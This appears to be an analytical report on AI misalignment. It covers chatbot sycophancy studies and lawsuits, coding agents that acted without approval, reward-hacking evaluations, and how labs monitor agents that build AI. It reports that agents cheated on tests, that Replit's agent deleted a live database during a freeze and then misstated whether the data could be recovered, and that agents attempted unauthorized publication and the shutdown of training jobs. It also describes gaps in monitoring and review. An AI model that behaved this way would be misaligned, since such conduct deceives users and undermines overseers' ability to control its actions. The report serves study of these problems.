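Sycophancy did not begin with that update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on questions about people's own conduct. Their GPT-4o dated from November 2024, five months before the update, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same study. They counted how often each model explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

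endorsement rate = endorsing answers ÷ (endorsing answers + answers that explicitly declined to endorse)

The first set of questions contained 3,027 general requests for advice. Human advisers (Reddit users and professional columnists) endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48% higher. This appears to mean 48 percentage points higher, or a rate of about 87%, because the paper plots it as a simple difference from the human rate.

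Another set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers judge whether they were at fault. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts in which readers had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The last set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents or pasting a former supervisor's signature onto new work. The models endorsed the acts in 47% of these.

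These high rates do not mean that chatbots gave bad advice half the time. The researchers selected the Reddit posts because readers had condemned the author, so the human endorsement rate was zero by design and a model could err only by approving. On the other two sets, the calculation leaves out neutral answers and those that approved only by implication. Most answers were left out, since the typical model gave 885 usable answers to the 3,027 requests for advice. But the pattern held when the researchers counted the omitted answers in various ways, and when they replaced Reddit's verdicts with those of paid crowdworkers.

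### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

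The table gives the effect of approval compared with disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. Some participants also wrote a letter to the other person. About 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval.

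People rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted their source more. In the live chats, they were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. They often described the flattering model as objective or fair. When the researchers labelled a reply as coming from an AI, participants trusted it less, but it influenced their judgement about as much as an unlabelled reply did. A notice telling users they are talking to a machine is therefore unlikely to help much.

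The experiments had no neutral condition, so they cannot fully isolate the effect of flattery. The comparison model in the live chats treated people's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the gap may have arisen because criticism made people doubt themselves, and people may have preferred the flattering model partly because they disliked the harsh one. The researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval, which makes a fair midpoint hard to construct. No one established who was at fault in the live-chat conflicts, and some participants may have been right to feel justified. Participants also reported only their intentions, minutes after the conversation, and some may have apologised later anyway.

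Even with these limits, the results describe a fault that can lead people to give a system more authority. Leonard Dung's point that people have a reason to avoid misaligned systems holds only if they notice the damage. Hospitals noticed that Watson was not worth its price. A man whose chatbot wrongly assures him that he did nothing to upset his wife gets no such warning. He feels better, trusts the chatbot more and is more likely to consult it about the next quarrel. His wife has a reason to object, but she was not in the conversation. If he clicks thumbs-up, his rating may help train the next model.

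Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve this, and they recommend that regulators require audits of a model's behaviour before release. OpenAI's withdrawal of its update shows that customers sometimes push a company to make its model less flattering. But those customers were reacting to embarrassingly heavy flattery, and milder agreement is much easier to mistake for good advice.

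### Judgement handed over in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often people let a chatbot judge or decide for them in ordinary use, which the experiments do not show. It covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers used Claude models to classify the conversations and summarise the patterns. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

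In their terms, a person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not truly her own, or her actions go against her values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone really values, so the study mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe:

- Reality distortion potential means that the chatbot could leave the user with false beliefs. In a severe case it confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user.
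- Value judgement distortion potential arises when the user asks the chatbot to settle what is right or who is a good person. In a severe case the user does this systematically.
- Action distortion potential arises when the user lets the chatbot make or script choices that depend on personal values. In a severe case this covers many decisions in different parts of life.

Deference alone did not count as disempowerment. Someone who follows good medical advice is still acting on her own values.

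About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, according to rounded figures that Anthropic published with the study. The rate was 1 in 2,100 for distortion of value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distortion of actions. Mild potential was far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of distortion. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

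In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest, and Claude wrote the messages for them, including emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. In another, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that people were persecuting the user. Anthropic stresses that Claude was not overriding anyone's will in such cases. Users asked what to do and usually accepted the answer, and Claude gave them one when it could instead have helped them think the question through.

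The study also found signs that some of the potential harm had actually occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some of them had sent a message Claude drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

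More than a billion people now use AI. If a billion of them each had one conversation a week, and the Claude rate held for every chatbot, about 760,000 conversations a week would have severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. The number of people would be smaller, because one person in a crisis may have many such conversations. The rate may also differ a good deal between chatbots, which attract different users and respond to them differently. Even for Claude, the rate is a rough estimate. The software's ratings fell within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels. The rate is also below eight in 10,000 conversations, so a few false alarms in that many would change it considerably.

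In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted a judgement that was not their own, and these users often expressed regret. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief still rated their conversations favourably. OpenAI plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which might catch a text message that a user regrets sending but would miss a delusion that the user still believes.

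High user ratings for disempowering answers do not necessarily lead the finished model to give more of them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts that invited such answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each prompt and let a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, choose among them. Giving the preference model more answers to choose from barely changed the share of disempowering choices. On these prompts, using a standard preference model would not have fixed the problem or made it much worse.

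The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

### What the state attorneys general allege

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. The states also claim that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves or others. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging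 ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports a further allegation that ChatGPT helps users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings.

The states want courts to order OpenAI to change how ChatGPT operates and to pay penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) noted the day after the filings that no court had found the allegations to be true.

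OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It said it would keep working with experts on safeguards and with states on industry-wide policies. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger restrictions.

Florida had already sued in June. Texas followed later in October, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the suit California filed in November. OpenAI also faces dozens of private lawsuits. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* describes a letter in which state officials complained of "sycophantic and delusional" outputs to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft,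 Anthropic, xAI and other companies.

OpenAI and the states give different explanations for ChatGPT's agreeableness. In its account of April 2025, OpenAI presented this as an accident, which would mean the model was misaligned with its developer. Arizona's complaint alleges that OpenAI concealed features that make ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic", and that the design maximises the time people spend on it, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. If Arizona is right, the chatbot was serving OpenAI's interests over its users'. OpenAI would find it hard to claim surprise at the effects of this agreeableness after May 2025, because by then it had publicly explained how user ratings can favour agreement and why this is a risk to mental health.

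It is hard to prove that sycophancy caused a particular suicide or attack. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues offer little help because they deliberately used fairly minor conflicts, whereas people in a crisis often have several serious troubles at once.

### Sycophancy in current models

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025. The newest was GPT-5, and the others included Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Developers have since released several generations of models, so the endorsement rates are not a fair estimate for the chatbots of late 2026.

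In January 2026 Anthropic said that sycophancy had been declining across generations of models but had not disappeared. It gave no figures with the statement, and it has an interest in reporting progress. The claim is still plausible, because researchers can now measure sycophancy and at least one large developer has promised to test for it before each launch.

Anthropic calls reducing sycophancy "necessary but not sufficient", because a user can still hand over her judgement to an honest chatbot by asking it to settle every question in her life and accepting whatever it answers. The company's safeguards at the time worked mainly on single exchanges, so they could miss dependence that builds up over months. Anthropic suggested studying patterns across each user's conversations and teaching people to recognise when they are giving up their own judgement. Studying those patterns would require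 following the same person over time, which the privacy rules for Anthropic's own study did not allow.

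## Coding agents allowed to act without approval

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, change code and run commands on a computer. Unlike a chatbot that drafts a message for a person to send, it carries out the steps itself, and it keeps going until it finishes the job or stops to ask something. The user chooses how many of these steps to check, and people tend to check fewer as they gain experience.

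### Who decides what

Suppose a baker asks a coding agent to add gift vouchers to her online shop. The agent finds the code for the checkout page, writes the new parts, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured how people and the agent divided the work in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

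Most actions a coding agent takes are harmless, but a single command can delete a year of order records. Claude Code's original default was therefore to show the user each command or file change and ask permission before proceeding. Users who tire of these requests can write a rule that approves a class of commands, or turn the requests off.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run commands without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to let almost any command through. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off.

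### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, his online community for software businesses, using an agent made by Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin declared a freeze on all changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. Nine days into the project, the agent nevertheless deleted the app's live database, which, according to SaaStr, held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

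The agent then told him he could not restore the data, but he restored it by hand, Fortune (2025) reported. Asked what had happened, the agent said it had panicked when its database queries came back empty, and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part".

These replies are weak evidence about the cause, even though they read like a confession. A language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what caused the mistake, and this agent had just given Lemkin false information about recovering his data. SaaStr called the false statement an attempt at concealment. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". If that is right, the agent's ignorance is enough to explain the false statement.

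The best-supported cause of the loss is that the agent had too much access. Lemkin had not realised that the app used one database for both testing and live data, so an agent that was supposed to be experimenting could delete real records. Replit's platform also had no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin's eleven warnings were text that the model might or might not follow, and the agent was able to delete data throughout.

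The deletion looks like an error, since it brought the app no closer to completion. The agent's earlier changes during the freeze are harder to classify. Training may have pushed it to keep making progress on the task even after the user said stop, which would be a divergent objective, or it may have lost track of the instruction. The public record does not show which.

Replit could fix the main problem without knowing the answer. Within days, Masad announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones, make restoring data easier and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. SaaStr welcomed the changes but still advised businesses to use agents only for prototypes and less important software for now. Two months later, having removed the agent's default access to live data, Replit (2025) introduced a choice of four autonomy levels, the highest of which offered "completely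 autonomous planning".

### Two near misses at Anthropic

Anthropic, which uses Claude Code for its own work, described two similar incidents in August 2026. In one, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, during a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods (small units of running software in a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automatic check blocked both attempts.

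Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* offers a useful list of reasons why an agent might do such things:

- It understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour.
- It makes an honest mistake, for example by treating a shared resource as its own.
- Someone has planted instructions in a file or web page that redirect it.
- It pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic uses "misaligned" only for this cause, and says it does not currently see it in practice.

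The agent's handling of the report was overeager, and it was also misaligned in the broader sense. The user wanted the report delivered and presumably wanted it kept inside the company. The agent delivered it without regard for keeping it internal, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's feed sacrificed whatever its objective left out. The most likely cause is therefore a fairly modest divergence between the agent's objective and the user's, which a clearer instruction might have corrected.

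Anthropic does not give the original request in the case of the training jobs, so the agent may have misjudged whose jobs they were or gone beyond what the user asked. Either way, it had too much access, because very few tasks require the power to end other work running on hundreds of chips.

Both accounts come from a post promoting the check that prevented the damage, and Anthropic chose which incidents to publish. But the company also admits to less flattering incidents from its internal log, in which agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster. More serious intrusions in 2026 arose from AI companies' own research and testing, when agents left test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

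### Learning to pass the test

Developers also often use reinforcement learning to train coding agents, but they reward the agents for writing code that passes automated tests. Passing the tests is a proxy objective for doing what the user asked.

Suppose the task is to repair the part of the baker's shop that calculates postage, and the tests check parcels of one, two and five kilograms. A proper repair passes, but so does a program that stores the three expected prices and charges the wrong postage for every other weight, such as three kilograms. If the agent's attempts at a proper repair succeed 40% of the time and the shortcut succeeds 95% of the time, the shortcut earns more than twice as much reward on average, and training will favour it unless the developer notices.

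Researchers call this reward hacking. As in Dung's boat-racing example, the agent does well on the measure and badly at the task. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three commercial coding agents for reward hacking and found explicit cases in OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5) and Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4). Google's Gemini CLI also misbehaved, though less blatantly. Tests hidden from the agent detected few cases that a second language model reading the code had missed.

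Those models are now several generations old. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for current models across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%. At the high end were Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed some of its other new tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's open-weight models were among the worst cheaters, so there is no obvious sign that the partnership improved their results.

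The differences between models matter more than any single rate. A rate of 0.8% suggests that developers can train most of this behaviour out of an agent, at least in situations like the ones tested. A firm that picks its model on price alone could end up with one that cheats in half of those situations.

These figures don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary jobs. A test of cheating has to offer a chance to cheat, but many everyday requests offer none, or the user would notice the cheating at once. The average can also hide large differences between scenarios. If each scenario had the same number of runs, a model could reach 0.8% by cheating in 20% of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A user whose work resembled that scenario would encounter cheating much more often than the average suggests.

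Gray Swan argues that even low rates are too high because agents meet such opportunities many times a day, as TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports. The arithmetic supports this, if the opportunities really are that common. At 0.8% per opportunity, and assuming that each is independent of the others, the probability of at least one case of cheating in 100 opportunities is:

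1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to break the rules, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-6.2 Astra and was tested on a very different kind of task, so comparing their rates doesn't show how much OpenAI's models improved. The American standards agency NIST, which searched records of past evaluations for cheating, warns that its counts reflect what its software detected and are not absolute statements about any model.

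### Teams of agents

Firms increasingly give a large job to several agents, each with its own role. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that some models behaved worse in such groups than alone, though one might expect the agents to check one another. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

The researchers set 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics. In ten, the AI had to advise a company in a situation modelled on an American regulator's enforcement case. In the other two, it had to write working software. One program was a news recommender meant to attract views, using data in which false stories drew more views. The other was a hospital program meant to save money without missing cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A single agent and a team of agents built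 from the same model each attempted every task. A language model graded the business advice twice, once as a consulting proposal and once against principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The researchers scored the software by running it.

One client was a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 declined to target the most profitable customers, calling this predatory, and suggested financial health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in poor neighbourhoods and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, and included a plan to minimise scrutiny by regulators. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics, according to Shen and colleagues' summary of the study.

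Single agents scored higher partly because they refused more often, and a refusal receives a perfect ethics score. But about 78% of the gap in the consulting tasks remained after excluding refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also gave single agents higher scores, with an average of 0.72 compared with 0.38 for teams.

The agents' messages suggest two causes. A manager agent split the work into narrow pieces, and agents given a piece such as financial projections did it without considering the wider consequences. Also, when one agent raised an ethical concern, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In one news task, an agent designed a strategy that maximised misinformation and sent it to a second agent for approval. The second agent approved it without comment, even though it had built a more balanced program itself. Reviewing agents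 often just ran the existing tests and passed the work.

A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, did much better on most of the tasks. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below those of the single agents.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business advice | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, both single agents and teams behaved better with the newer model, but the gap between them stayed the same. The two GPT models in the study showed no consistent gap between single agents and teams. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

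The effect therefore depends heavily on the model, and these results are weak evidence of its size in the models of late 2026. The tasks were also simulations that deliberately set profit against ethics. Shen and colleagues claim only that good behaviour by one agent does not guarantee good behaviour by a team of agents, and their evidence is enough to support that. A deployer might also have little reason to notice the problem, because the bank in the loan task would have received what it asked for, as UnitedHealth did with its shorter nursing home stays.

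### Less scrutiny, or a different kind

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with about 5% for new users.

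Anthropic thinks people move from approving every action to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would be reasonable, since an experienced manager treats a competent employee the same way. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which may be because the agent made fewer mistakes for them to correct.

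The findings could also mean that people have mostly stopped looking. The Decoder, reporting on the same study, stressed that experienced users grant much more freedom without intervening much more often. Even these users let about nine in ten turns finish uninterrupted. The rise in interruptions may also be less significant than it seems, because users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing one and have little need to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more input.

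People's reasons for interrupting agents do not suggest that they were watching closely for danger either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In another 17%, people found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Some corrections may well have prevented harm, but these categories do not show how often that happened.

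Under the older method, users accepted 93% of permission requests in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in those it published in August 2026. Most requests concern safe commands, so a high acceptance rate is not necessarily a problem. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they paid more attention to what the agent was going to build than to each step.

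Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people were reading the approval requests. In each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so an engineer with a live database might be more careful. Still, the result weakens the case for requiring approval for every action, and people who stopped requiring it may have lost little protection.

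The experiment does not show that monitoring works any better, because it had no group that monitored. Researchers would need such a group to decide between the two readings. They could randomly assign experienced users to approve each action or to watch and interrupt, give both groups similar tasks, and insert the same harmless imitations of dangerous commands. If the people watching stopped more of the commands before they took effect, the move to monitoring would be sensible. If they stopped fewer, experience would be making people careless. Following the same users for a year would also help, because the existing figures compare beginners with people who liked the product enough to stay.

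### Giving the approval to software

Coding agents that act without approval appeal to firms because they can keep working while nobody is watching. The robotics company Nuro has agents do research overnight and reviews the results in the morning. Claude Code's "auto mode" makes this easier by sending risky-looking actions to a second AI model, which allows or blocks them in place of the user. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people using auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a shared body of code), but it does not explain how it made the comparison. Keen programmers may be more likely both to turn on auto mode and to write a lot of code, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure their quality.

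In the experiment with testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed, so having them check its decisions as well would have raised the total to just 943.

It did worse in an earlier test, letting through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the software identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic said then that auto mode was clearly better for people who had switched off permission requests, but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed each request carefully.

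Evidence from ordinary use favours auto mode, though less decisively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. The company had added a control in response to known faults, then gave the agent more freedom under it, which is better than leaving the faults alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice depends on reviewers being much more attentive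 than the testers, six out of seven of whom approved the dangerous command.

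## AI companies that delegate their own research to AI

Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code to build the next version of Claude. Agents write the code that trains the new model, run experiments and help test it. If the agents pursue something other than what the company wants, the fault might end up in a model that millions of people use.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, calls this kind of delegation "handoff". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three parts: doing the research, reviewing it and making decisions about it. Handoff is complete when AI agents develop their own successors without human direction, review or approval. Apollo has a stake in the subject because it offers monitoring software and has taken steps towards working as an evaluator inside AI companies, which it described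 in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). But most of the figures in its handoff report come from the AI companies, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

### How much of the work agents do

By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been over 80% in May, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and in the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. At OpenAI, agents put in 5.7 workdays of effort for every workday of a human researcher.

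These numbers are weak evidence of who is in charge, because an engineer who specifies each change and reads the result has delegated little beyond the typing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore introduced an index of how independently Claude works. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "AI leads", they complete most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

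In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. In nearly two-thirds of the work, people still gave close direction and put the pieces together, so Pistillo and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that AI companies are close to handing off the execution of research completely.

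IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how staff and agents had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the level of AI involvement. Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI's work. Still, modest grading errors could not explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, as long as the company graded both months in the same way.

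Staff have good reasons to delegate. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, although another Claude model judged what counted as success.

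### Fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic checks its agents with two kinds of software. An online monitor examines every action on the company's most-used internal platform before it takes effect. In August 2026 it screened more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Another system later examines transcripts, the records of what each agent did. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

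Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but it can be estimated from the share that the software flags. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts that share at one to two in every thousand:

100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million transcripts a week

100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million transcripts a week

People read about one in every one to two million transcripts, and one in 2,000 of those that the software flagged. OpenAI's figures imply that its monitoring sent between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its coding agents' transcripts for review.

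The Anthropic calculation counts only the transcripts that the monitoring system sent to people to read. It leaves out the automated monitors, which examine everything on the platform, and ordinary code review, where the engineer who set a task may read the result before merging it. Another Claude model also reviews each proposed change to the code. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes, the reviewer found about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website. Most transcripts presumably record harmless work, so people don't need to read them all, but whether reading 50 is enough depends on how well the software selects them.

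Outsiders have little evidence about how well human reviewers handle the cases that AI monitors flag. Apollo has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting faults in records of agents' work, but no company has published a similar test of its reviewers. Anthropic has admitted that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review or of the summaries that reviewers receive. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work and measuring how many get past both the software and the reviewers. American airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting fake images of weapons into scans.

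Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes weaknesses in ordinary code review, summarising an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. An agent submits its code with an explanation of what it did and why, and reviewers who read the explanation tend to accept it. Reviewers also judge what is normal by the agents' accumulated code and tests. If the agents consistently overlook one kind of error, the tests will gradually come to miss it too.

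Timing also matters, because agents keep working until someone stops them. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. A large incident could take much longer to review. If it produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks to read them all. A company would surely assign more staff in an emergency, but Pistillo and colleagues doubt this would be enough in a severe case.

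Outside investigators have also had to delegate review to AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent three people to examine a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the incident, because reading the records by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one.

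### Decisions that people still make

Companies have delegated decision-making less than any other part of their research. People still choose the broad direction of research, and senior staff or safety committees decide whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. The body of the Apollo report confirms that major approvals remain with people. Its summary cites the 26% figure as evidence that important decisions, including safety assessments and deployment, are increasingly passing to AI agents, but a person approves the output even at the "AI leads" level.

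AI companies are starting to hand smaller research decisions to AI. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on the safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so the agents had not solved the underlying problem.

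Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a good next step in research. It found 129 points in real coding sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. This suggests that the models are improving at decisions that make up much of everyday research. It does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the test only used moments when people had chosen badly.

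Requiring a person to sign off on a decision may not keep it under human control. In one recent trial, experts mostly chose what their AI agent favoured. The Oxford and SaferAI analysis of published safety procedures found that one named role can allow temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but nobody is publicly named as responsible for withdrawing that permission. A company may have assigned that responsibility privately, but outsiders cannot tell.

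### Why human work becomes more expensive

Anthropic predicts that if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, human review will become the bottleneck in AI development. Pistillo and colleagues explain the resulting pressure with Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl set out in 1967 for computers that split a job among several processors. Applied to research, it gives the overall speed-up when agents take over part of the work:

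speed-up = 1 ÷ (human share + agents' share ÷ how much faster the agents are)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Writing code and running experiments takes 90, and choosing the question, checking the results and approving the next stage takes 10. If agents do the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days. Even if they do them almost instantly, the remaining work still takes 10 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed tenfold.

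The company can go faster only by reducing the ten days of work that humans still do. If it delegates five of those days, the project takes five days instead of ten, a twentyfold speed-up compared with the original 100. Before the company had agents, cutting five days of checking would have shortened the project only from 100 days to 95. Now the same cut doubles the company's speed, so staff are much more tempted to drop a check, even if they trust the agents no more than before.

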